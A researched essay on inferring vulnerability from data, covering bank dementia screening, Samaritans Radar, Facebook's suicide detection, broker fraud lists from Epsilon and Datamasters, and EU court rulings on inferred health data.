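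Delaying a payment is more intrusive, but it can prevent an unrecoverable loss. Since 2016, US states have passed laws that let financial professionals hold suspicious transactions and call trusted contacts. Earlier research cited by Gresenz and colleagues found that such laws reduced financial abuse of older people. Delaying a legitimate payment can mean a late fee for the customer, or the loss of a house if the payment was a deposit. But the bank can base a delay on the payment itself, without guessing at anyone's memory, because a large transfer to a stranger is a reason to check at any age.

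A flag alone would not justify taking control of someone's account. In *The WALLET Study*, researchers reviewed older people's current-account statements and then interviewed each person about what they had found. They concluded that even real memory loss does not establish that someone lacks financial capacity, and that assuming it does conflicts with respect for people's autonomy. A bank could reasonably follow the same order, looking at the pattern first and then asking the customer to explain it.

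Trained staff can do much of this without an algorithm. In 2019 AARP, an American organisation for older people, started BankSafe, a programme that teaches bank employees to notice signs such as repeated questions and sudden large withdrawals. AARP estimates that training at more than 1,500 institutions has prevented $550 million in losses, according to Vitalia Kashevarova's (2026) summary of a Bloomberg report for the Russian news site Vesti. A cashier may also know that a customer has always asked everything twice, which transaction data would not show.

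### Acting early, and who else would want the flag

The best reason to act early is that some protections can be set up only while a person still has mental capacity. In the UK, a power of attorney is one of these, and only about 15% of adults have one. A phone call that leads a customer to set one up in time could protect them better than blocking payments, and it would do little harm if the customer turned out to be well.

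*The Financial Impact of Cognitive Decline Before Dementia Diagnosis* (NBER, 2026) summarises a paper in which Jing Li and colleagues tracked the wealth of 2,312 Americans who developed dementia and 8,431 who did not. About six years before onset, the first group's households were on average $30,000 poorer than the second's. By onset the gap was nearly $125,000. Lower earnings and medical bills explained little of this, and the researchers attributed it mainly to bad financial decisions.

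People who received a timely diagnosis later recovered some of their wealth, while those with a late diagnosis or none kept losing it. This is only weak evidence for acting early, because people who are diagnosed in time may also have attentive families who would have sorted out the money anyway. The largest losses were also in shares, bonds and investment accounts, which a bank that holds only someone's current account cannot see. The losses from late payments were smaller. Nicholas and colleagues estimate them at $383 to $670 per household in fees and penalty interest over the four years before diagnosis.

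The main objection is that a bank is also a lender. A customer in early decline is a worse credit risk, so the bank's lending department would want to see the flag as much as the department that protects customers. Credit scoring can already make it harder for these customers to borrow, without anyone inferring dementia. Missed payments lower their scores, and Gresenz and colleagues point out that this limits their borrowing just when they may have to pay for care. A flag would let a lender cut someone's credit before they had missed a payment and describe this as protection.

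Screening for dementia based on late payments would probably burden some groups more than others. The effect of early dementia on late payments was at least twice as large for Black Americans as for white Americans, partly because doctors tend to diagnose Black patients later. The screen might therefore find more of the Black customers who need help, but it would also wrongly flag people of any race who pay late because they are short of money.

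When they opened their accounts, customers in the Lloyds study consented only to the use of anonymised data for research. Under Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, that consent doesn't settle whether the bank may assess a named customer's memory, let alone share its assessment with the lending department.

A flag would also be useful to a criminal, who can tolerate errors that a bank cannot. Someone who stole the list of 1,300 flagged customers and rang them all would reach 350 people in early decline, compared with about 65 if they rang 1,300 of the bank's older customers at random. A bank could avoid keeping such a list by showing staff a warning only while a customer is trying to make an unusual payment, and then deleting it, but this would not help a customer whose only symptom is unpaid bills.

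## Samaritans Radar: a charity app that flagged distressed people to their followers

On 29 October 2014, Samaritans, a British charity that runs a telephone helpline for people in distress and works to prevent suicide, launched a free web app called Samaritans Radar. The app scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed on Twitter and emailed the subscriber when a tweet suggested that its writer was struggling to cope. The charity suspended the app on 7 November after many complaints and closed it permanently the following March.

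### How the app worked

The app looked for set phrases such as "hate myself", "help me" and "tired of being alone", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. Some of the phrases came from Cardiff University researchers who had analysed websites where people write about suicidal thoughts.

In *Trying out Samaritans Radar*, the blogger celesteh described signing up and receiving alerts, two of which arrived 7 and 20 minutes after the tweets appeared. Each email linked to a page that showed the tweet and asked whether the subscriber was worried about it. Clicking "yes" brought up sensible advice to check whether the tweet was out of character, gently ask how the person was doing, and pass on the helpline's number. Subscribers never had to say how they knew the person. The blogger pointed out that a manager could receive alerts about someone who worked under them.

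Nobody at the charity read the tweets before the alerts went out, but its system stored every flagged tweet and a count of the flags against each person. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, described these records in a letter that the data protection specialist Jon Baines posted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). The counts came close to ranking strangers by how distressed they seemed, although there is no sign that anyone used them that way.

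Many alerts were false, because people also use these phrases in jokes, song lyrics and film quotes. Jonathan Scourfield, the Cardiff academic whose research supplied some of the phrases, gave the example of a pupil who feels suicidal about a boring maths lesson. In PsyPost's *How suicide prevention app alerts you to signs of distress on Twitter* (2014), he wrote that a trial with 300 young people had removed some false positives. Even so, Digiday reported, citing the technology news site The Register, that only 4% of flagged tweets were genuine. The ICO also quoted this figure, but neither it nor Digiday explained who had judged the tweets or how.

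The charity justified the app partly by citing a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of worrying tweets and suicide rates. As with late payments and dementia, an association between rates is weak evidence of whether a particular person is in danger.

A false alert did less damage than a frozen bank account, because a friend could see that the tweet quoted a song lyric and delete the email. But a friend who had deleted twenty false alerts might not open the next email.

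### Who agreed to the scanning

By 2 November the app had 3,000 subscribers and was tracking 1.64 million accounts, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). For each person who had signed up, the app scanned about 550 accounts, and the charity had not told the account holders or asked their permission.

Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* explains that the app's opt-out list, or "whitelist", was originally for organisations whose ordinary tweets contained the trigger phrases. After complaints, the charity let individuals join it by sending a direct message. This could help only people who had heard of the app. It also required them to give their names to the organisation they wanted to avoid, as the technology writer Adrian Short objected in his petition, *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014).

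### The case for a second chance

Samaritans had identified cases in which people wrote about suicide on Twitter, got no reply and went on to kill themselves. On a busy timeline, a friend can easily miss a tweet sent at three in the morning. The charity stressed that subscribers received only tweets they could have read anyway, and said the app gave them a second chance to see a call for help. Scourfield thought many people would consider the app "benign surveillance", because it prompted friends to offer support and did not involve professionals.

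celesteh added that companies were already mining tweets on a much larger scale without telling anyone, and that a bully could look for unhappy tweets by hand. Both points are true, but the second underrates how much work the app saved. Few bullies would watch hundreds of accounts day and night, and with Radar they only had to check their email.

Anyone on Twitter can follow a public account, including a former partner, a classmate or a stranger with a grudge, and any of them could subscribe to the app's alerts. The app's designers seem to have assumed that followers were friends. Short pointed out that even a well-meaning follower may not know how to help.

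The tweets were public, but the app made them much more likely to be read and attached a judgement about the writer's state of mind. Someone with forty followers who tweets in the middle of the night can reasonably expect almost nobody to read it. In Nissenbaum's terms, the subject and recipient stayed the same, but the sender and the type of information changed, because a remark from the writer became something close to a health assessment from a well-known suicide-prevention charity.

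### Whether people stopped posting

People with mental health problems used Twitter to talk to and support one another, often using phrases that triggered the app. Many wrote that they would now censor themselves or leave. How We Get To Next's *Together in Public* reported that some had locked their accounts or left. Short also wrote that the app was discouraging some people from phoning the helpline.

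This is evidence of a chilling effect, meaning that people stop doing something harmless or useful because they fear being watched. The evidence isn't strong, because it comes from people who chose to comment during a week of anger over the app, and nobody seems to have counted how many stopped posting or for how long. Still, these were the people the app was for, and Samaritans gives the worry about self-censorship as one reason for the suspension. A chilling effect would also have defeated the app's purpose, because the app could find only people who kept writing openly. Joe Ferns, the charity's policy director, had argued at the launch that failing to address such conversations risked "driving them underground", but his critics feared that the app would do this.

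There is even less evidence on whether the app helped or harmed anyone. The charity published no case of a life saved, and the ICO knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered damage and distress while the app was running. The app ran for only nine days, which was too short a time to learn much about either. But the charity chose to run the experiment, and much of the risk fell on the people whose 1.64 million accounts were scanned without their having chosen to take part.

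### Who was responsible, and whether "vital interests" covered it

The UK's Data Protection Act 1998 placed its main duties on the "data controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. On 4 November the charity said it was neither the controller nor the processor of the information passing through the app. It added that the app used only public tweets and that, if the charity were the controller, exemptions were likely to apply because "vital interests" were at stake.

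Baines replied the next day in *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (Information Rights and Wrongs). In May 2014 the EU's highest court had ruled that Google was the controller of the personal data in its search results, even though other people had published the web pages, because Google decided to collect, organise and display the data. Samaritans had done much the same with tweets. Baines also asked how the charity could run a whitelist if it had no role in the processing. If Samaritans was not the controller, the controller's duties would presumably fall on the app's subscribers, few of whom can have expected that.

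Baines pointed to ICO guidance that limits the vital interests ground to matters of life and death, such as giving a hospital the medical history of someone badly hurt in a road accident. The processing must also be necessary, and the organisation must be unable to get consent or have a good reason for not seeking it. Samaritans could have asked people whether they wanted friends to receive alerts about them. It also had no control over what subscribers did next, which makes it hard to argue that the alerts were necessary to save anyone. The exemption might well cover passing on one tweet in which someone announces an immediate suicide attempt, but it is a much less convincing basis for scanning more than a million people to find that tweet.

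The ICO sent its letter on 19 December, after the charity had suspended the app. It concluded that Samaritans was the controller and had probably processed sensitive data about people's mental health. It rejected the argument that this was acceptable because the tweets were public. An organisation must still use public information fairly, and people would not expect their tweets to trigger an email from Samaritans. The ICO therefore considered the app "unlikely to be compliant" with the Act. It did not discuss vital interests in the letter, so Baines's answer to that argument is an expert's opinion, not the regulator's finding.

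In March 2015 the charity's chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, conceded that Radar was "not the right online tool" (Civil Society, *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently*, 2015). The charity deleted the data and spent six months consulting the public about online support, a consultation it should have held before launching the app.

### Facebook's alerts to trained reviewers

Facebook began using machine learning to look for signs of suicide risk in 2017. Card (2018) writes in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that the software considered the words of a post, the time of day and the comments underneath. A comment such as "Tell me where you are" suggested greater danger than "I'm here for you". Early versions raised too many false alarms, flagging posts with phrases such as "so much homework I want to kill myself". The engineers reduced these false alarms by training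 the software on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless.

Facebook sent flagged posts to trained employees instead of to the writer's followers. If a reviewer thought the person was at risk, Facebook showed that person helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, Facebook could call local authorities. Bullies could not subscribe to these alerts, and a reviewer could dismiss a post that only quoted a song lyric before anyone else was alerted.

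But a platform's reviewer can send the police to someone's door, which a Radar subscriber was less likely to do. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024) objects that platforms can do this without the person's knowledge or consent, and that their procedures are not transparent.

Facebook's published results are mostly counts of activity. Card reported that the scanning had led to over 1,000 "wellness checks", or visits by first responders, by September 2018. Two months later Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that first responders had reached about 3,500 people with its help over the past year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US*. His figure may include cases that users had reported. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) reports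 that in the United States the software detected more than 80% of the accounts that Facebook and Instagram referred to local organisations and emergency services between August and October 2020. So it probably found people whom nobody had reported. None of these figures shows how many of the people were in danger, how many visits were mistakes, or whether fewer people died.

Facebook excluded the EU from the start. In November 2017, an executive attributed this to "sensitivities" but declined to discuss them (Fortune, 2017). Becker's Hospital Review attributed the exclusion to the GDPR, which did not apply until May 2018, but Facebook may well have been preparing for it.

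The fullest account is in the *Annual Report 2020* (2021) of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Facebook's data protection in the EU. Facebook approached the commission in early 2019 with a plan to notify police and voluntary organisations about users at risk. The company relied on a public-interest exemption in the GDPR, but the commission questioned the legal basis and the safeguards, and suggested consulting public health authorities. In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the software only to remove posts that broke its rules, and the commission raised no significant concerns.

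So in the EU, the software could hide a distressed person's post from others but could not send it to a reviewer who might get the writer help. Hiding the post protects readers but does little for the writer. Mosseri announced in an April 2022 update that reviewers had begun receiving flagged posts from the UK but still received none from the EU. Meta's current description, *Suicide prevention*, mentions only "many countries" where it uses the technology to get people help.

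### Letting the person choose who hears

Samaritans clearly meant Radar to protect people, but the app sent its inferences to thousands of people who might not share that aim. Newer systems restrict the recipients more carefully. Instagram now alerts parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide or self-harm, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets an adult user name one person for ChatGPT to alert, and that person must accept the role. Trained staff check each case before an alert goes out, according to IT Brief UK.

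| System | Who learns of the inference | What the person concerned knows or chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | Any follower who subscribes | Nothing by default, but can opt out after hearing of the app |
| Facebook's scanning | Reviewers, sometimes emergency services | May learn of it only when help arrives |
| Instagram's alerts | A supervising parent | Receives notice that such alerts exist |
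| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Reviewers, then one chosen adult | Chooses the contact and gets a warning before any alert |

Parents are not always the best people to alert. Carroll (2026) reports in *Instagram to notify parents if teens search for suicide content* that one online safety charity warned Instagram's alerts could leave parents "panicked and ill-prepared". Letting people choose their own contact seems the best of these arrangements, although it doesn't help someone who has nobody to name.

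It also covers only what users write about themselves. Someone who pastes a friend's posts into a chatbot and asks whether she is suicidal is much like a Radar subscriber, and the model cannot tell whether the two are really friends. A false alarm is less likely than it was with Radar, because the user is asking about one person who already worries them. The model could start with the advice that Radar gave after a subscriber clicked "yes", and add that the user should call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. A real friend can act on that advice without the model judging whether she is suicidal, and it would give a bully almost nothing to use against her.

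## Lists of likely victims: Epsilon, Datamasters and targeted advertising

Data brokers, companies that trade in information about people who are not their customers, sell guesses about who is vulnerable, and some have sold them to swindlers. The best-documented case is Epsilon Data Management, one of the largest marketing companies in the world. Between July 2008 and July 2017, its employees knowingly sold data on more than 30 million Americans to senders of fraudulent letters. Epsilon admitted this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which prosecutors agreed to drop a conspiracy charge if the company complied for thirty months.

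### How Epsilon chose the names

Many of the letters were either prize letters or astrology letters. The prize letters were official-looking notices that the reader had won a fortune and only had to pay a small fee to collect it. One offered $2,451,768 for $20. In the astrology letters, a supposedly world-famous psychic claimed to have had a vision about the reader and offered to reveal more for a fee. Both kinds were form letters sent to thousands of people, and those who paid got nothing of value.

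Epsilon had about 2,000 clients at any time, including ordinary businesses and charities, and a database of 100 million US households. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2022) and the agreement describe how it produced a list:

1. A client handed over records of its dealings with existing customers.
2. Epsilon combined these with records from other clients, mostly in the same industry.
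3. A model used the combined records to predict which people were likely to respond to the client's next mailing.
4. Epsilon sold the client those people's names and addresses.

This is a normal way to sell tulip bulbs, since people who buy from one catalogue tend to buy from another. In prize fraud, though, the existing customers are victims, and each swindle improves the list for the next one. *Data Brokers, Elder Fraud, and Justice Department Investigations* (Simmons and Sherman, 2022) describes the same loop at two other brokers, Macromark and KBM. Macromark had realised that the best list for a fraudulent mailing was made up of people who had already fallen for similar letters.

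The records stayed useful even after a swindler had gone out of business. In November 2014, a federal court ordered one of Epsilon's astrology clients to stop committing mail fraud. Eleven months later, an Epsilon employee offered a prospective client a model based on that firm's victims and remarked that the firm "got popped in Q2 of this year".

Another client bought nearly 100 lists and took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*. The scheme defrauded more than 12,000 of them more than 20 times each. Most of the cheques listed in the indictment were for $20. If this client's victims paid about the same each time, the people defrauded more than 20 times were less than 6% of the victims but lost at least a fifth of the money.

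The indictment also lists four cheques that one victim, R.H., posted within five weeks in 2016. The cheque numbers run from 1030 to 1068, so R.H. may have written about 35 others in between. The indictment doesn't show where those went.

### What the employees knew

Epsilon's employees called the people on these lists "opportunity seekers" and the clients "opportunistic". In 2017 Epsilon signed up a client that sent prize letters and used Gmail addresses and a private mailbox. The client had registered its name less than sixty days earlier, yet claimed to have 178,000 customers. David Lytle, who recruited clients, noticed all this and told a colleague to limit how much the client could owe Epsilon, in case someone shut the client down. Epsilon sold it 5,000 names. When the client stopped mailing, Lytle joked that perhaps its owners had gone to jail. Shortly afterwards, Epsilon supplied it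 with another 24,000 names.

Epsilon paid $150 million under the agreement, including a $22.5 million penalty and $127.5 million for victims. In May 2024 a jury convicted Lytle and Robert Reger, a former senior vice president, of conspiracy and numerous counts of mail and wire fraud. A third manager had pleaded guilty in 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data*. In September 2024 the court sentenced Reger to ten years in prison and Lytle to four. Both appealed, and at a hearing in January 2026 the judges questioned the conspiracy case against Lytle, according to Konieczny (2026) in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*.

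The unit that sold the lists brought in only about 1% of Epsilon's revenue. But the company admitted that business with fraudulent clients had also improved the models it used for legitimate clients. Simmons and Sherman object that the settlement required Epsilon to vet its clients but not to remove what those models had learned from victims.

### Why predicting response finds vulnerable people

Epsilon's models predicted whether someone would respond to a letter, which didn't require labeling anyone as confused, lonely or in debt. Yet Epsilon admitted that the "opportunity seekers" were frequently elderly and vulnerable Americans.

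Most people throw away a letter from an unknown psychic. Those who pay are more likely to have trouble judging the letter, to be lonely enough to welcome a personal letter, or to need money badly enough to hope it is true. A model trained to find similar people will tend to find others with the same vulnerabilities, even if its data doesn't record health or loneliness.

Suppose a swindler writes to 10,000 older people, of whom 500 have early dementia. If 5% of those 500 pay, compared with 1% of everyone else, he gets money from 25 people with dementia and 95 without. People with dementia are 21% of those who pay but only 5% of those who got the letter. At these invented rates, paying the swindler would have a likelihood ratio of 5 for dementia, compared with about 1.05 for a missed payment six years before a diagnosis.

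A bank that used such payments to test for dementia would still be wrong about nearly four in five people. These errors would not matter to the swindler, because the other 95 people also paid him.

The court documents do not establish how much the models helped to identify likely victims. They don't list the models' inputs, so age may have been one of them. Some of the data came from charities and businesses with many older customers, which would have skewed the lists towards older people before any modelling. The documents also don't compare the response rate with that of a random mailing. They show that swindlers kept paying for the lists, which suggests that the lists worked.

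### What a rule about sensitive words would miss

A chatbot trained to decline any request that mentions someone else's health, age or state of mind could still help a swindler find victims. He could upload the records of his past customers and ask which of 50,000 other people were most likely to answer his next mailing. That request mentions none of these things, and a company that sells flower bulbs by mail might make the same one. The same problem arises for laws such as the EU's ban on AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

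Anyone who read the letters could easily tell the two requests apart. New clients generally gave Epsilon samples of what they planned to send, and an employee could see without statistical analysis that thousands of people could not all have won the same prize. The settlement therefore requires Epsilon to check its clients' history and review their letters when the risk justifies it.

A chatbot could also sensibly ask what the mailing will offer before ranking anyone, although a swindler could show it a harmless letter and send a different one. Epsilon has to have some way of checking that clients send the letters it reviewed, but a chatbot cannot check this within a single conversation.

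Such checks also fail when managers want the sale. At KBM, the finance department found complaints that a prospective client was a scam and refused it credit, which blocked the deal. A vice president and a general manager got the decision reversed, and KBM licensed more than 100,000 names to the client. The same general manager had earlier read another client's fraudulent letter and written, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people."

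### Lists sorted by illness

Datamasters, a reseller in Texas, sold lists of people grouped under labels such as illnesses, which Epsilon's clients did not need to find their targets. Its list of ailments included 435,245 postal records under "Alzheimer's", along with 247,113 phone numbers and 86,758 email addresses. Other lists covered addiction, bladder control, older people in general, and homeowners paying high interest on their mortgages. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025), announced in January 2026, reproduces these details from the company's advertising.

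Prices for consumer lists started at $40 per thousand names, with a minimum order of 5,000. If the Alzheimer's list sold at the starting price, a swindler with no past victims or predictive model could have bought 5,000 names for $200 and the whole postal list for about $17,400.

The agency did not allege that any swindler bought one of the lists. *CPPA fines data broker selling lists of Alzheimer's patients*, by Smalley, reports that Michael Macko, the agency's head of enforcement, called reselling such lists "a recipe for trouble" and warned that in the wrong hands they could be used for more than advertising. The order doesn't explain how the company's suppliers decided who had Alzheimer's. If they relied on purchases, for example, the list might include many relatives who were buying for someone else.

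The agency fined Datamasters $45,000 for failing to register as a data broker, as California's Delete Act requires brokers to do every year. The Act sets the fine at $200 a day, according to PPC Land's *California data broker fined $45,000 for selling health condition lists*. Datamasters was unregistered from 1 February to 13 September 2025, which is 225 days if both dates count, and at $200 a day that comes to $45,000. The fine would have been the same whatever lists the company sold. The order also bars Datamasters from selling Californians' data, but it does not stop the company from selling the Alzheimer's list in other states.

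Datamasters first told the agency that it did no business in California, although its website advertised records of 204,218 students there. The owner then said that the company had filled nationwide orders without removing Californians' records. A few days later, after hiring lawyers, the company called that statement inaccurate and said it screened every list. In the settlement, it admitted missing the registration deadline but neither admitted nor denied the finding about nationwide orders.

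In *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, argues that American consumer privacy laws barely distinguish a list of people with acne from a list of people with Alzheimer's. He prefers the 2015 code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body, which required members to get people's consent before using sensitive health data for advertising. The code judged sensitivity by several factors, including how serious a condition is and whether most people would consider it private, and it counted Alzheimer's as sensitive. This is better than treating all health data alike, but it might not cover a list like Epsilon's, which names no condition.

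Datamasters also sold predictions. It advertised 3,370 "Consumer Predictor Models" of what people would buy next, in categories such as insurance and health purchases. California law counts inferences about a person as personal information. In August 2026 the state fined another broker, LocateSmarter, $116,490 for registering late and making it too hard for people to opt out of the sale of their data. LocateSmarter's data sometimes included guesses about whether people were "litigious", according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CalPrivacy Brings First Action Against a Data Broker Under Both the CCPA* (2026), but the fine was not for making those guesses.

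### A label that nobody asked for

In January 2014, the office-supply chain OfficeMax sent a man in Illinois a promotional letter addressed to "Mike Seay, Daughter Killed in Car Crash". Seay's 17-year-old daughter, Ashley, had died in a crash with her boyfriend the year before. He seldom shopped at OfficeMax and had never mentioned her death to the company. "That's not their business," he told the Los Angeles Times (*Dad gets OfficeMax mail addressed ‘Daughter Killed in Car Crash’*, 2014).

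OfficeMax first said that it had rented the mailing list through another company. It later said it had asked for a list of businesses and home offices, without personal details, and had since improved its filters for flagging inappropriate information, according to IAPP's *OfficeMax Blames Data Broker for Daughter Killed Mailing*. CNN reported that an executive also apologised to the family.

The company's explanation is plausible. The full line on the envelope ended "or Current Business", so the phrase had probably slipped into a field meant for a company's name. OfficeMax also had nothing to gain from reminding a man of his daughter's death. But somebody had recorded her death beside his name, and that record would have been valuable to a swindler looking for grieving parents. OfficeMax's filters might keep such a phrase off future envelopes, but they wouldn't remove it from the broker's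 database.

### Advertising to a mood

In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document in which Facebook executives described how the company could tell when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "worthless". The analysis drew on their posts, photos and other activity, and covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand, some of them only 14.

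Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that it used anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. The company conceded that the research had not gone through its usual review.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, contradicted this before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that the company had identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and had shared this with advertisers. If a girl deleted a selfie, for example, an advertiser could take that as a good moment to show her a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony "divorced from reality".

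Wynn-Williams was senior enough to know, but she lost her job at Facebook in 2017 and published a hostile memoir. Facebook accepted that the analysis of teenagers' moods existed, so the evidence that it studied them is strong. The evidence that advertisers used the results is weaker because it rests largely on her account.

Facebook's point about aggregated data offers limited reassurance, because an advertiser can target a group's low moods without knowing how any one person feels. According to press reports, the document also described how young people's moods changed over the week. An advertiser could use that pattern alone to show advertisements to all young people on the days when they tended to feel worst.

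### A score, a label or a moment

An exploiter would have needed something different in each case:

| Case | What the exploiter needs | What he learns about a person | Would a rule about sensitive words catch the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | A score for how likely each person is to respond | Only that they may pay | No |
| Datamasters | A label, such as an illness or a costly mortgage | The supposed condition | Yes |
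| Facebook document | A moment when people feel low | Possibly nothing about any individual | Only if he mentions the mood |

OfficeMax held a label too, but apparently by accident and with no plan to use it.

A label is the easiest of the three for a model to recognise. It is also the one a well-meaning user is most likely to mention, because a daughter worried about her father's memory will say so. A rule against sensitive words would therefore stop both her and the buyer of an Alzheimer's list, but not Epsilon's clients. Labels can also stay useful for years. Alzheimer's disease doesn't go away, so a broker can sell the same name repeatedly until the person dies.

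A vulnerable mood may pass within hours, so anyone who wants to exploit it has to reach the person almost immediately. That would usually require help from the platform that detected the mood, which could refuse. A chatbot that reads old messages for a salesman is less useful for this, unless he also gives it access to new messages as they arrive.

A score is the hardest to police because the same calculation has many ordinary uses. It can even protect people, since a bank or the postal service could use a list of likely victims to warn them before the next scam letter arrives. Epsilon's settlement similarly required the company to open its records to an administrator who would compensate victims. That effort has returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people.

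## When an inference counts as sensitive data in European law

California fined Datamasters for failing to register, but in the European Union its Alzheimer's list itself would almost certainly have been illegal. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health, which includes collecting, analysing and selling it, unless an exception applies. It is harder to say whether the ban covers a guess about someone's health, but since 2022 the EU's Court of Justice has mostly ruled that it does.

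### A ban with ten exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR has a closed list of special categories: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. To process any other personal data, a company needs one of six general legal grounds, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not override. To process special category data, it needs both one of those grounds and one of Article 9's ten exceptions.

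Suppose a bank wanted to screen its older customers' payments for signs of dementia. These are the exceptions it would be most likely to try:

| Exception | Would it cover the bank? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Yes, for customers who agree and understand what they are agreeing to |
| Vital interests | Rarely, because the customer must be physically or legally incapable of consenting |
| Data the person has manifestly made public | No, since customers do not publish their bank statements |
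| Health or social care | No, because this is for care under professionals bound by secrecy |
| Substantial public interest | Only if EU or national law provides for it, as UK law does for some safeguarding |

The first two exceptions fit early dementia poorly. A customer in early decline can usually still consent, so the bank has to ask him. But his consent means less as his decline progresses, and he may stop understanding the question well before anyone declares him incapable.

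### Where the four vulnerabilities fall

Information about a person's cognitive decline is health data even if nobody has diagnosed it. In 2003, under the law that preceded the GDPR, the Court held that a Swedish church volunteer, Bodil Lindqvist, had published health data when she wrote on her website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. A model's statement that a named man shows signs of memory loss is much more medical than Lindqvist's remark.

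Debt is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but companies that infer it still have to follow the regulation's general rules, including limits on automated decisions. In 2023 the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A model that searches bank statements for missed loan payments will also process any clinic bills, donations to a mosque or union subscriptions in them. These can reveal a person's health, religion or union membership, which are all on the list.

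Loneliness and grief fall outside the list of special categories unless they indicate a health condition. If a model writes that a woman is lonely and probably depressed, only the inference about depression is health data. Inferring that she has prolonged grief disorder would also produce health data, but noting that she was recently widowed would produce only ordinary personal data. The label that OfficeMax printed on Mike Seay's envelope, "Daughter Killed in Car Crash", would probably not have been special category data in Europe. The GDPR does not cover data about the dead, so Seay could have relied only on its general rules on data about himself.

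The law's list of sensitive data mostly reflects a fear of discrimination and persecution, which explains why it includes union membership but not bankruptcy. It is a poor guide to which people fraudsters would target.

### What the Court has ruled about clues

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests and name their spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. One director, known in the case as OT, contested having to file one. In August 2022 the EU Court of Justice held in his case, C-184/20, that publishing the partner's name was processing special category data, because a reader could work out OT's sexual orientation from it "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

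The ban applied whether or not the commission made the deduction itself. By the same reasoning, the father's emails in the salesman's files might count as health data even before a model reads them. But a partner's name usually makes sexual orientation fairly obvious, so the case did not settle whether the ban applies when the data gives only a weak clue.

The next case, Meta v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21), arose after Germany's competition authority barred Facebook from combining, without users' consent, their Facebook data with records of what they did on other websites. Facebook obtained those records through tools such as the "Like" button embedded in other sites. In July 2023 the Court held that collecting data about someone's visit to a site connected with a special category, such as a gay dating site, falls under Article 9 if the data can reveal information in that category. It left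 the German court to check whether Facebook's data could reveal such information.

The Court added three points that matter a great deal for language models:

- The information does not have to be correct. A false inference that the father has dementia is therefore as sensitive as a true one, which seems right, because a false one can also cost him his bank card.
- The company does not have to be looking for it. The salesman could not escape Article 9 by explaining that he only wanted to know who repeats himself.
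- The information does not have to concern the user. It can be about any other person, so the father gets the same protection as someone who typed the question.

Under the same ruling, if a company collects data in bulk without separating the sensitive items, the ban applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. For example, a mailbox of four hundred emails will nearly always contain at least one sensitive item.

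In Lindenapotheke (C-21/23), a German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist needed customers' explicit consent to process their orders. The Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule, thought that an order supports only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the buyer's health. People buy cough syrup for their children, for example, and keep painkillers at home in case they need them.

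In October 2024 the European Court of Justice disagreed with its Advocate General and held that an order for a medicine is health data, even though the medicine is only probably for the person who ordered it. The court added that an order can reveal somebody else's health, for example if the customer has it delivered to a relative or mentions that relative in a message. The German Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling in March 2025 and found against the pharmacist who sold the medicines.

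This means that in Europe, a list of Alzheimer's patients built from purchases, like the one Datamasters sold, would be just as sensitive even if it wrongly included patients' relatives.

The Court has narrowly interpreted the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, which a company that reads public posts might hope to use. On the day of the pharmacy ruling, it also decided a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned at a public event that he is gay. The Court held that this remark did not entitle Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered outside its platform, to choose advertisements for him.

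In a later case, someone posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. In December 2025 the Court treated the false advertisement as special category data and held the marketplace responsible along with the advertiser. Operators like Russmedia must identify advertisements that contain such data before publishing them, and refuse any that concern someone other than the advertiser unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies.

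### How weak a clue can be

None of these rulings sets a minimum strength for the evidence. For example, a missed payment only very slightly raises the chance that an older customer has early dementia. If any increase were enough, every record of an older customer's missed payment would count as health data.

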